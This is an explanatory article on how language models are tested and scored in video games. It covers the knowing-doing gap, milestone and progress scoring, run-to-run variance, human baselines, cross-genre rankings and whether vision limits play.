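In NetHack, models sometimes failed to act on what they knew about the game, which Paglieri and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap". Models often left the dungeon by the first staircase soon after they started, which ends the game immediately. When Paglieri and colleagues asked the same models in a separate conversation what this would do, the models answered correctly. Models also often died from eating rotten food, although they knew it can kill, and some died from overeating although the prompt had warned them against it.

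A good score on a quiz about a game is weak evidence that a model can play it. During play, the model has to recall the relevant fact about rotten food without a direct question to prompt it, while also reading a map and looking for something to eat.

A related gap remains in much newer models. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 systems on moments from BabyAI and other simulated environments, customer service, web navigation and programming. For each moment, a system had to pick the next action from a list and separately answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. Most of the systems were fast models that score the options without writing any reasoning. The one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose a correct action in 88.4% of 19,663 cases. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question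 correctly.

That last figure is less striking than it sounds, because GPT-6.1 Sol answered all the factual questions correctly in 94% of cases. Most of its errors would have come after correct reading even if reading had no effect on its choices. In fact, it chose the wrong action in about 10% of the cases it had read correctly and about 30% of the others. Misreading still makes a wrong action much more likely, but it has become too rare to explain most of the errors.

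The factual questions might also have left out something that the model needed to know. To check this, Li, Krishnan and Padman generated situations in which the answers fully determined the right action. Some models answered every question correctly and always chose the right action when they received only the facts. When the same models had to find the facts in the full history and act on them, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. A simple program that combined the models' own answers chose the right action at least 96% of the time, so the models had the necessary information but failed to combine it.

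In more natural situations, a missing plan was often the bigger problem. In a simulator of household tasks, telling a fast model called JEV the next subgoal improved its accuracy by 16 percentage points, while giving it more facts added at most 5. All 14 competent fast systems also chose wrongly in the same 141 cases despite reading them correctly, and chance alone would have produced no such overlap. If many different models fail in the same situations, a second try by the same model may not help much.

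An agent can fail to act on what it believes in a short task as well as a long one. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated what models believed about their situation in text gridworlds, using both the models' own reports and their internal activity. The models often represented the situation more reliably than their actions suggested. Such a lapse may waste a few moves in a small gridworld, but a single one can lose the whole game in NetHack.

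### The newest results

The easiest tasks in *BALROG* are now too easy to be of much use. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a study of agents that learn reusable skills, used only one of the five BabyAI tasks because an agent without such skills had already reached the ceiling on the other four. In the remaining task, the agent must pick up one object and then go to another.

NetHack is still difficult. The highest score among the released leaderboard games is 20.61%, which Fox and colleagues attribute to GPT-6 Astra. A score of 20% means that about 20% of human games that got equally far ended in a win, not that the model completed a fifth of the game. The top score comes from the best of five games, so it is not directly comparable with the averages from 2024, but the best single game at that time ended on the third dungeon level. The official harness still provides only the last 16 observations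 and no tools.

Fox and colleagues raised the scores by improving the agent's memory. They used a programming agent that could run code and search files, and recorded every observation and action in a log. The agent could search this log instead of relying on a summary. Its best score in a first game was 25.7%, with GPT-5.6.

Each agent also played five games in a row, which shows how much retries help when the agent remembers them. With GPT-5.6, the best score in each series averaged 24.5% if the agent kept its log and 13.5% if it had no log. The two versions were much closer in the first game, so most of the difference came from what the agent could carry over from earlier deaths. The best series reached 40.8%. However, all five games in a series started from the same random seed, so some of what the agent learned may have applied only to that dungeon.

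Kimi K3 took longer to benefit from the log. It played poorly in the early games with or without the log, but with it, its best score rose from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth games. A test that stopped after three games would have missed most of this improvement.

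## How is progress through a long game scored?

The simplest way to score a game is to record whether the player won. This doesn't help compare models that never win a long game, because a model that walks in circles in the first room gets the same zero as one that loses to the final boss. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that agents often advance towards a goal without reaching it. Researchers therefore give partial credit, and how they award it can change which model scores higher.

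### Milestones in VideoGameBench

Princeton University's VideoGameBench gives credit for milestones, which are fixed points in a game such as the end of a level. Its rules limit the model to raw frames and forbid anyone to intervene during a run, but they allow written hints. For example, the instructions for Doom II mention that doors usually have blue triangles beside them and that 14 presses of an arrow key turn the character 90 degrees.

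On the Gemini Plays Pokémon livestream, viewers marked the model's progress by hand. Zhang and colleagues automated this for many games, starting from YouTube walkthroughs, which are videos of a person playing a whole game. From each video they chose frames that every successful player must see. When a player defeats a Gym Leader in Pokémon, for example, the game always shows the same background and text, whatever route the player took. The frame's position in the video sets its score, so a frame halfway through is worth 50%.

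A program then looks for these frames on the agent's screen. An exact comparison would fail if a single pixel changed, so the program converts each picture into a perceptual hash, a string of ones and zeros that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. It then counts the positions where two strings differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110100 and 10010110 have a Hamming distance of 2. A distance below 12 normally counts as a match, but the limit for the platform game Kirby's Dream Land is 6 to 8.

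Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score of 0.48% came from a single milestone, the first in Kirby's Dream Land. That milestone was worth 4.81%, and the model reached none in the other nine games, so its average over ten games was 0.48%. The person in the walkthrough reaches that milestone in about a minute. The times in the table are approximate and are derived from the benchmark's time limits, which are 20 times the length of each walkthrough.

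| Game | First milestone | Score | Time in the walkthrough | Score at the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby's Dream Land | First warp star | 4.81% | 1 minute | 13.82% |
| Pokémon Crystal | First Pokémon | 0.93% | 6 minutes | 8.85% |
| Doom II | End of the first level | 0.81% | 2 minutes | 2.31% |
| The Need for Speed | Victory in the first race | 12.54% | 11 minutes | 24.19% |
| Civilization | Victory in the whole game | 100% | 15 minutes | None |

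Civilization has only one milestone, so it is still scored as win or lose. The other games have long stretches without credit. In Pokémon Crystal, a model earns nothing between getting its first creature and defeating the first Gym Leader, about 54 minutes later in the walkthrough. In Kirby's Dream Land, the last milestone before the end credits is the start of the final stage, at 66.58%, so a model that lost to the final boss would score the same as one that had just entered the stage.

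The scores also reflect how long an expert took, which may have little to do with what is difficult for a model. The first badge in Pokémon Crystal adds 7.9 percentage points and the sixth adds only 2.1. The people in the videos already knew the games, so the percentages don't account for time spent exploring.

Matching frames can also fail. If the limit on the Hamming distance is too strict, the program can miss a milestone because the character's health bar differs from the one in the video, while too loose a limit can make it credit a milestone that the agent has not reached. The Incredible Machine marks a finished level with only a tiny picture of a textbook, which barely affects a hash of the whole screen, so Zhang and colleagues planned to compare smaller parts of the screen in such cases. The method also requires every player to pass through the same scenes in roughly the same order,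 so it would not suit a game in which players choose their own goals.

### What the zeros concealed

Because almost every score was zero, Zhang and colleagues also estimated progress by hand. They found the moment in the walkthrough when the player reached each model's furthest point. On the seven public games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.07%, GPT-4o 1.05% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.00%. Gemini came third by this measure, though it had the top score on milestones.

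Even this order depends on Civilization, and the researchers describe their estimates for that game as very noisy because each playthrough starts differently. Without Civilization, Gemini leads again with 1.14%, followed by Claude with 1.10% and GPT-4o with 0.90%. The models' scores were too close to each other and to zero to support any ranking.

The recordings were more informative than the milestones because the models failed in different ways, and milestones could not show whether a model had misread the screen or lost track of its goal. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash misread the screen and spent all its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. In Link's Awakening, GPT-4o wrongly concluded that it had already spoken to a character because it was standing next to them. In Pokémon Crystal, it forgot that it was supposed to deliver a package.

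The three practice games showed clearer differences between the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the clicking game, while GPT-4o hit three of the ten targets and Gemini 2.0 Flash hit none. But Gemini 2.0 Flash solved six of the ten mazes, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the dragging game, the seven models completed only one level out of 70 between them.

The researchers checked the interface by playing through it themselves, and completed all three practice games. They also reached the first milestone in Kirby's Dream Land and Doom II, despite a delay of at least half a second before each action took effect. So a person could pass the early milestones that most models missed, but the check does not show how hard the later ones would be.

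Mistakes in the model's instructions may have lowered some scores. For games that ran on MS-DOS, an old PC operating system, the instructions described a red grid and blue dots to help the model aim the mouse, but neither was on the screen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this error. The instructions for Pokémon Crystal described the beginning of Pokémon Red, where the player chooses between Bulbasaur, Charmander and Squirtle. Crystal begins in a different town and offers three other creatures.

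Zhang and colleagues posted their paper on 23 May 2025 and last revised it a week later, so its scores are for models from early 2025. Newer models have since played some of the same games. In September 2026, *GameBoyWorlds* tested five models on 500 short tasks from ten Game Boy games, including Pokémon Crystal and Link's Awakening. The models had 75 steps per task, and the harness used a second instance of the model to set subgoals and give hints. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks.

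That figure is not comparable with 0.48%, because each task begins at a chosen moment in the game and has a nearby goal, such as fishing for a Pokémon. *GameBoyWorlds* tested an agent with planning and memory on two complete fan-made Pokémon games, and in both the agent failed to reach the first milestone, obtaining a Pokémon. As in VideoGameBench, a score based on major milestones alone could not measure how far the agent had got.

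### Other ways to keep score

A harness with access to the game's internal values can measure progress more finely. If a value such as the number of coins starts at *b* and the task is to raise it to τ, a player who reaches *v* has covered (*v* − *b*)/(τ − *b*) of the distance. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, uses a measure of this kind and keeps the best value from each run. This gives credit for partial progress but can overrate a run that went well only briefly. A player who needs 50 coins, collects 40 and then loses them all scores 80%, the same as a player who keeps all 40.

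A score based on internal values can also miss progress if nobody has specified which values matter. In *Game2Player* (2026), one model builds and repairs the test environments while others play in them. In one player model's report on the puzzle game There Is No Game, progress stayed at 0.9 after a letter O had fallen. The environment was not recording later events in the story. The builder model fixed this by tracking each of the game's variables as soon as it appeared.

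Many games have a built-in score, so researchers don't have to define one. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, uses this score for seven simulation games, dividing the score on the screen when the agent runs out of steps by the highest possible score. For most of its games, it uses milestones instead. Three of its authors each went through the full walkthroughs and kept only the milestones they agreed on.

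An in-game score can depend on the instructions as well as on skill. *AtariBench* (2026) reports that a short instruction about survival could change how models played and how many points they earned, since in some games a player who stays alive has more chances to score. It therefore gives each run a fixed 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if the player loses. This makes runs easier to compare but removes much of the penalty for dying, and avoiding death may be what matters most in a long game.

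To turn points into a percentage, researchers also need to know the highest possible score. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) distinguishes exact maximums, which rest on a proof or an exhaustive solution, from partial and estimated ones. The maximum in its game Gemforge is exactly 791 points, but the 320 points for Catnip are an estimate. If a perfect player could earn 400 points in Catnip, a model with 320 would score 100% instead of 80%. The overall score also depends on how the games are weighted. Five of the 20 count three times as much as the others, so they make up half of the total.

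Some goals are hard to express as a number. In BASALT, a set of open-ended Minecraft tasks that the survey describes, people compare the results. A model could do this more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the player. For example, if GPT-4o stood next to the character in Link's Awakening, a model acting as judge might also conclude that they had spoken and award the point.

*GameBoyWorlds* uses a model's judgement within the harness but not for the final score, which a program computes by comparing frames. A second instance of the model checks whether each subgoal is complete rather than relying on the player's announcement of success. One training method in the same study relied much more on the model's judgement. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, proposed its own tasks, attempted them and kept the attempts it judged successful as training data. Training on this data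 made the agent worse, although wrong judgements are only one possible reason.

Once several models can finish the same task, a benchmark can compare how fast they do it. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) had agents play Pokémon Blue from screenshots and counted the frames of play before they earned the first badge. The game shows about 60 frames per second.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Playing time | Multiple of the record |
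|---|---|---|---|
| Human world record | 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 44 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

A milestone score would be the same for all three models, although the slowest took three times as long as the fastest. It would also be far above the scores from 2025. VideoGameBench gives 8.85% for the first badge in Pokémon Crystal, a similar game.

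Speed cannot replace milestones as a measure of progress, however. Kimi K3 stalled near the beginning of the game, so it had no finishing time to compare. Reaching one milestone quickly may also make later ones harder to reach. An agent that stopped to train a strong team before the first badge would earn that badge later, but might be better prepared for the remaining seven.

### How many runs are enough?

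A score from one run may depend heavily on luck. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on Kirby's Dream Land, it reached the first milestone four times. A single run would therefore have given it an overall score of 0.48% about four times in five and zero otherwise, for an average of about 0.38%. Four successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

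The model also scored zero in all five runs of Doom II and all five of The Incredible Machine. The measured variance was therefore zero, but the result is still uncertain. A model with a 40% chance of passing a milestone in each run would still miss it in all five runs about 8% of the time.

Averaging more runs makes a score more precise, but slowly. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to be from its true value, is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of single runs and *n* is the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. In *AtariBench*'s older tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ran until the game was over, scores in the space shooter Phoenix had a standard deviation of 106.6 points. The standard error would be about 48 points for five such runs, and was about 19 points for the 30 that the researchers made.

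The number of runs needed for a reliable score depends on the game. Three runs might be enough for one game but tell us almost nothing about another. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) had models write programs to play small games and tested each program with ten random seeds, which set the chance events in a game. Scores varied a lot between seeds in the tile-merging puzzle 2048 and the jumping game Doodle Jump, but much less in Minesweeper and Chrome Dino.

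Repeated runs cost most in long games. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet once on each of VideoGameBench's seven public games cost $88.90 in total. The Civilization run cost $30.00 and the Doom II run only $0.40, but both were far shorter than the rules allow. Zhang and colleagues stopped a run after $30, or about 2,000 steps, without a new milestone. At that price per step, a single Doom II run that used the full allowance of nearly 300,000 steps in the paused version of the benchmark would cost about $4,500.

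They also stopped a run if the screen had not changed for more than 100 steps, if the agent lost more than three times in the same place, or if it lost without damaging any enemies. They reasoned that the agent could see only its last 20 steps, so it was unlikely to escape after being stuck for 100. This is plausible for the models of 2025, and they saw no sign that runs that went on slightly longer did any better. But the rules would be a problem for a stronger agent, because they end runs in some of the situations that would test whether it can recover.

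Precise averages are easier to get with short tasks. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49.3% on 500 tasks in *GameBoyWorlds*, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points if the tasks are independent. However, these results can't show whether an agent could complete the tasks in sequence.

Researchers can also learn more from a few runs by comparing agents on the same tasks. *GameBoyWorlds* tested 27 versions of its harness on three games, once each. A single task changed the score by 2 to 3 percentage points, so small differences between two versions meant little. The researchers therefore compared many pairs of versions that differed in only one part. Versions that gave the model written descriptions of recent changes on the screen beat those with no history in 19 of 27 comparisons, lost in six and tied in two. If the comparisons were independent, a split at least this uneven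 would happen by chance about 1.5% of the time. They reuse the same tasks, so they are not fully independent, but the pattern is still better evidence than any single difference. A supervisor that planned subgoals won ten comparisons and lost nine against one that only corrected errors, so planning had no clear benefit.

An agent's best result over many attempts measures something different from its average result. In another part of *SpeedrunBench*, agents repeatedly edited and replayed a complete list of button presses for the first level of Super Mario Land. Starting from a human run of 6,017 frames, GLM 5.2 cut the time to 5,643 frames when it could try only one version per turn. When it could try up to 200 per turn, it reached 2,314 frames, within 3% of the world record, after about 220,000 attempts over about 114 hours. Fujinuma and colleagues report both conditions. Much of the second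 result came from the number of attempts, so reporting it alone would have made it look like a sign of skill at the game.

Repeating old tests when a benchmark changes is also expensive. After Epoch AI banned certain cards in EBR-bench, its card-game benchmark, it reran only three older models under the new rule. It is reasonably confident that the ban would not have affected the others, but warns that their scores may not be directly comparable with newer ones.

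### Choosing a human baseline

A human baseline is the score of human players under stated conditions. *GameWorld* based its own on two computer science postgraduates. The one who had never seen the games or tasks completed 55.3% of the tasks and averaged 64.1% progress, with the same limit of 100 actions per task as the models. The limit may explain some of the failures, so a newcomer might score higher without it. One newcomer's results also can't show how much people differ. Conditions also differed between the humans and the models, because the game paused while a model generated its reply.

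Recruiting more players solves only part of the problem. *AI GameStore* used the median of about eleven people per game, which is much less sensitive to one unusual player, but each person played for only two minutes. Measuring how people do in a 20-hour role-playing game would require paying each of them for 20 hours, and those who gave up would probably differ from those who finished.

Recordings of games that people have already played are much cheaper. The walkthroughs in VideoGameBench amount to a human baseline of one expert per game, who knows the route in advance. Fujinuma and colleagues use verified world records, which are free and leave room for models to improve. But a record is the best result from a community of players who may have practised for years, so it is a poor guide to ordinary play. Claude Opus 5 took 44 minutes to earn the first badge in Pokémon Blue, four times as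 long as the record holder. The expert in the Pokémon Crystal walkthrough took about an hour to earn that game's first badge. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can be far behind the record and still be faster than a competent person who is not racing.

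## How do models fare across many different games?

A model that quickly earns its first badge in Pokémon may still do badly at a platform game. To see how far skill carries over, researchers test the same models on many games and compare the rankings. Strong models beat weak ones in most games, but the order of the leading models changes from genre to genre, and many of the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance.

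### Twelve commercial games

*Orak*, which the game publisher Krafton developed with Nvidia and several other institutions, contains two well-known games from each of six genres. Most of its tasks cover only part of a game. In Pokémon Red, for example, the goal is to defeat the first Gym Leader, and the score is how many of 12 story events the agent triggers on the way.

All the games share one interface, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside programs. Each game has its own server, and so does each helper module, such as those for planning or reviewing the last action. At each step, the model retrieves the game's state, works through the modules assigned to that game and sends an action. A researcher can therefore add a new model without rewriting anything for each game.

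In the main results, the models received only a text description of the game's state, and the harness left out details that a player doesn't need. In Super Mario, the character runs to the right by itself, and the model receives the positions and sizes of objects and chooses how high to jump. *Orak* acknowledges that this preparation makes conditions favourable for the models.

The team tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025. Eight were open models from the Llama, Qwen and Minitron families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The other seven included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each is an average of 3 to 20 attempts. The human scores are averages across three novices.

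| Game | What the score measures | Best model | Model score | Human novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III | Stages cleared | o3-mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| Super Mario | Distance before dying | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 100.0 |
| Ace Attorney | Correct courtroom responses and steps taken | o3-mini | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Her Story | Video clips needed to solve a mystery | GPT-5 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
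| Pokémon Red | Story events up to the first badge | GPT-5 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| Darkest Dungeon | Battles won, survivors and their stress | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7 | 90.3 |
| Minecraft | Target items crafted | o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Stardew Valley | Farm profit in 13 game days | GPT-5 | 92.3 | 69.8 |
| StarCraft II | Wins against built-in opponents | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 33.3 |
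| Slay the Spire | Floors reached | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.9 | 52.9 |
| Baba Is You | Progress through the first stage | GPT-5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2048 | Progress towards the 2048 tile | o3-mini | 25.3 | 22.7 |

In nine games, at least one model beat the novices, and GPT-5 matched them in one more. This comparison overstates the models' performance because it uses the best model for each game, chosen after the fact. No single model beat the novices in more than five games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average rank, beat them in only three. The human scores are also rough. The novices' score of 33.3 in StarCraft II, for example, reflects one win in three games.

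### Which model is best depends on the genre

The next table averages the two games in each genre for the six models with the best overall ranks.

| Model | Action | Adventure | Role-playing | Simulation | Strategy | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 | 62 | 89 | 67 | **76** | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 67 | **91** | **83** | 26 | **55** |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 75 | 66 | 76 | 62 | 13 |
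| o3-mini | **34** | **79** | 45 | 65 | 20 | 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 72 | 77 | 64 | 33 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 75 | 83 | 54 | 37 | 16 |

OpenAI's o3-mini leads in action and adventure games but comes last of the six models in role-playing and strategy games. It scored highest in Ace Attorney but triggered none of the 12 story events in Pokémon Red. GPT-4o comes second in action, simulation and strategy games and last in puzzles. An overall ranking therefore depends heavily on which games the researchers include.

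Larger differences in ability are more consistent across games. The eight Llama, Qwen and Minitron models all scored zero in both Minecraft and StarCraft II, while the other seven models each scored at least 25 in both. Super Mario hardly separated the models. Their average scores ranged from 18.7 to 38.0, and a model's score typically varied by around 10 points between attempts.

Some of the reversals may be luck. In StarCraft II, GPT-4o scored 100 and GPT-5 scored 25, and the reported variation is consistent with GPT-4o winning four games out of four and GPT-5 winning one out of four. If the two models were equally good and won five of their eight games in total, a split this uneven would happen about one time in seven.

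The choice of modules may also have favoured GPT-4o. For each game, *Orak* used the combination of modules that worked best for GPT-4o as the default for every model. In Ace Attorney, GPT-4o scored 85.3 with this combination and between 50 and 53 with the alternatives. This may help explain why GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had the same average rank as GPT-5.

The ranking can even change within a single game. Against computer-controlled fighters in Street Fighter III, the small open model Minitron-8B came fifth out of 15. Minitron-8B came first when eight of the models fought each other, all playing the same character. In StarCraft II, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won only half its games against the built-in opponents but came first when seven models played each other. *Orak* suggests that playing against another model changes the dynamics of the game. The tournaments were short, with three rounds per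 pair of models in Street Fighter III and one game per pair in StarCraft II.

### Thirty-four browser games

*GameWorld*, released in April 2026, has more games but shorter tasks. It has 170 tasks, five for each game, and the games include browser versions of Tetris, Pac-Man, Temple Run 2 and Wolfenstein 3D. In each task, the model sees screenshots and has 100 actions to reach a target. If the character dies, the game restarts and the model continues with its remaining actions.

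The scores come from 233 internal variables across the 34 games, so the scoring program never has to interpret a picture.

The benchmark also compares two kinds of action interface. A computer-use agent sends raw key presses, mouse movements and clicks. A "generalist" agent chooses from named actions such as "jump" or "move left", which a fixed program translates into key presses or clicks. Five models played with both interfaces, and using named actions changed average progress by only −0.8 to +1.8 percentage points. The difference was probably small because each named action still stands for one short command. The model doesn't have to work out which key to press, but it still makes the same number of decisions, which it wouldn't if each command carried out a whole sequence.

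The table shows average progress towards the target for the three best generalist agents and the two human players, one a complete novice and the other an expert who had studied the rules and practised the controls.

| Genre | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 26.3% | 29.3% | 28.3% | 55.5% | 73.9% |
| Platformer | 41.2% | 36.7% | 37.0% | 65.6% | 88.0% |
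| Puzzle | 54.8% | 56.2% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 77.1% |
| Runner (dodging obstacles while moving forward) | 55.4% | 52.6% | 51.9% | 72.0% | 87.8% |
| Simulation | 21.1% | 16.9% | 16.6% | 62.0% | 86.0% |
| All games | 41.9% | 40.6% | 39.3% | 64.1% | 82.6% |

The gap was wider for task completion. Gemini 3 Flash completed 21.2% of tasks, compared with 55.3% for the novice and 77.1% for the expert. In a simple copy of Minecraft, for example, one agent collected 90% of the resources it needed but ran out of actions before finishing the task.

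As in *Orak*, different models led in different genres, but the differences were often tiny. The researchers ran the whole benchmark ten times with each of two Qwen models, using both interfaces, and the standard deviation of overall progress was 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. If the leading models vary by about as much, the 1.3-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. Scores within a genre are even less certain. The simulation games have only 20 tasks in total, so completing one more raises the success rate by five points.

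The difficulty of the genres was much more consistent than the ranking of the models. All 18 combinations of model and interface made the least progress in simulation games, which involve jobs such as stocking a shop or coordinating two characters. The human players did not find these games unusually hard. Strong and weak models scored similarly in runner games, where every combination, even with a model of only 7 billion parameters, scored between 49.0% and 55.6%.

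The researchers also grouped the games by the main ability each requires. Models made the most progress in games of logic and rules, such as Minesweeper, and in games of quick reactions. They did much worse in three games that require little except basic control and good timing, such as one in which the player drops a moving block onto a stack. These games are simple for people to understand, so a game's difficulty for people may not predict its difficulty for models. Malformed commands explain little of the failure, since on average only 0.8% of the agents' actions were invalid.

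### A newer model on the same games

The *GameWorld* leaderboard was out of date within six months. In October, *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 170 tasks, using a harness that stores every frame and lets the model reopen old frames or enlarge part of a picture. Over three runs, the model completed an average of 63.3% of the tasks and made 79.3% progress. It did better than the novice but worse than the expert.

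Both the model and the harness changed, so the rise from 21.2% does not show the effect of either one alone. Han and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially worse with a minimal harness, so the newer model cannot account for the whole improvement.

They found an even larger change on the ten public games in *AI GameStore*, where 100 is the human median. Leading models from 2025 had scored about 8 on the full collection of 100 games. GPT-5.6 Sol with the visual harness scored 120, 149 and 140 in three runs on the ten public games. A few very high scores can raise such a result a lot. With a geometric mean over ten games, scoring ten times the human median in one game, rather than matching it, raises the overall score by 26%.

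Both sets of games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, and Han and colleagues cannot rule out that some were in its training data. These results predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The *Orak* scores are even older and are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Full stories and three-dimensional worlds

Few of these tasks follow a game to its end. One exception is the adventure-game benchmark *FlashAdventure*, where, according to *GameWorld*, agents have to complete the full story of each of 34 games. A computer-use agent judges whether they have reached the milestones.

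*PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in Pokémon Legends: Z-A, a modern 3D game. The player controls the camera, so a door or a character may be out of view or behind something else. The agents saw only the picture, while a separate program read the game's memory to check whether they had succeeded. Each of the ten quests has three kinds of instruction. One lists the steps and describes what to look for, another lists only the steps, and the third gives only the final goal.

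The best model depended on the wording. With visual descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 61%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 44%. With the steps alone, Gemini 3 Pro led with 74%, and Claude scored 58%. The type of task also mattered. With visual descriptions, GPT-5.2 completed 93% of the tasks that involved interacting with people or objects but only 25% of those that involved navigation.

*PokeGym* reports that agents struggled mainly with getting free after becoming physically stuck, rather than with planning. Weaker models often failed to notice that they were stuck, while stronger models noticed but still couldn't get out. Runs with more of these deadlocks succeeded less often, though some correlation is inevitable because a stuck agent uses up its limited steps.

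The table below summarises the main results. The tasks and scoring differ too much for comparisons between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Games | Input | Scoring | Best model and date | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Orak* | 12 commercial games | Mainly text | Each game's own measure, scaled to 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025): average rank of 3.5 among 15 models | Three novices, who beat it in nine games |
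| *GameWorld* | 34 browser games | Screenshots | Tasks completed, from game variables | Gemini 3 Flash (April 2026): 21.2% | Novice 55.3%, expert 77.1% |
| *GameWorld* with the harness from *VISTA* | The same 34 | Screenshots and stored frames | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol (October 2026): 63.3% | The same |
| *AI GameStore* with the harness from *VISTA* | 10 public games | Screenshots and stored frames | Geometric mean relative to people | GPT-5.6 Sol (October 2026): 120 to 149 | Median 100 |
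| *PokeGym*, instructions listing the steps | One 3D commercial game | Screenshots | Tasks completed, from game memory | Gemini 3 Pro (April 2026): 74% | Human demonstrations guided the step limits |

### Is vision the bottleneck?

A common explanation for poor play is that models cannot see the game properly. Benchmarks that use only images cannot test this, because a low score could come from poor vision, poor planning or both. *V-MAGE* (2025), for example, has five games, with more than 30 levels in total, chosen to be "visually irreducible", so that a description in words could not replace the picture. A better test gives the same model the same information once as text and once as an image.

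*Orak* includes such a test for five games where the screen shows everything in the text description. The table shows scores averaged across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Game | Text only | Screenshot only | Both | Human novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter III | 20 | 21 | 26 | 20 |
| Super Mario | 34 | 27 | 30 | 100 |
| Stardew Valley | 65 | 3 | 51 | 70 |
| Baba Is You | 47 | 16 | 42 | 100 |
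| 2048 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 23 |

Vision clearly limited the models in Stardew Valley, where they earned almost nothing from screenshots but nearly matched the novices with text. It also mattered in Baba Is You. In 2048, however, the models did equally badly with both kinds of input, so poor vision cannot explain their low scores. Text that gave exact positions also helped little in Super Mario, closing only about 7 of the 73 points between the models' screenshot score and the human score.

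Even the large gap in Stardew Valley may overstate the problem with vision. A text description puts the screen into words and also picks out what matters, such as the state of the crops and the player's remaining energy. A model given only a screenshot has to find these details itself.

Adding a screenshot to the text often did not help. Across 11 games and the same three models, it lowered the score in 18 of 33 comparisons, raised it in 10 and made no difference in 5. Many of the changes were small, but GPT-4o fell from 85.3 to 53.5 in Ace Attorney. The model still had all the text, so the picture may have distracted it.

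These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer comparison gave a different answer. Han and colleagues used their harness to test GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar grid games. The score compares how many actions the agent and first-time human players take. A level that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit. When they replaced the images with grids of numbers and changed nothing else in the harness, the score stayed about the same, but the agent took slightly more actions and used more than twice as many tokens.

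Images even seemed to work better than text in a basic harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3 with images, compared with 13.3 with text in the organisers' own test. The two tests accessed the model in different ways, so the input format may not explain the whole gap. Images may help by leaving more of the context window for reasoning, since a 64-by-64 grid takes about 4,000 tokens as text but only about 308 as an image.

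The pictures in ARC-AGI-3 are simple blocks of colour. Letting the agent also request exact colour values as numbers raised its score from 94.1 to 99.0. When Han and colleagues drew the same games in 3D, with the same rules, the score fell to 84.1, which is good evidence that more complicated pictures still make a game harder for the model.

A test without gameplay supports this. On 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly from a single look and 63.2% when it could enlarge parts of the picture. People answered 92.3% correctly.

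Vision also seems to matter a great deal in 3D games. A later version of the *PokeGym* study used GPT-5.4 in an agent that adjusted its visual processing, strategy and action shortcuts between attempts. The agent completed 60.2% of the tasks, compared with 39.8% without the visual adjustments, 47.0% without the strategy adjustments and 50.4% without the action shortcuts. The later version therefore calls vision the dominant bottleneck, while the original emphasised getting unstuck. These explanations may partly describe the same failures, because an agent caught on a railing has to see it before finding a way around it.

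## What do complete Pokémon playthroughs show?

Most benchmarks end a run soon after the agent gets stuck. People who stream whole Pokémon games usually let the agent continue, sometimes for months, so viewers can see whether it ever gets unstuck. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, launched Claude Plays Pokémon on Twitch in February 2025. He told Engadget that he wanted to learn how Claude handles very long tasks.

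Pokémon suits tests of long tasks because it waits for a slow model and takes a person roughly 25 hours to finish. Players spend much of that time on mazes and on errands that depend on one another. In Red and Blue, for example, small trees block some paths. To remove them, the player has to get the move Cut by completing a quest aboard a ship, catch a creature that can learn it, add that creature to the team and teach it the move.

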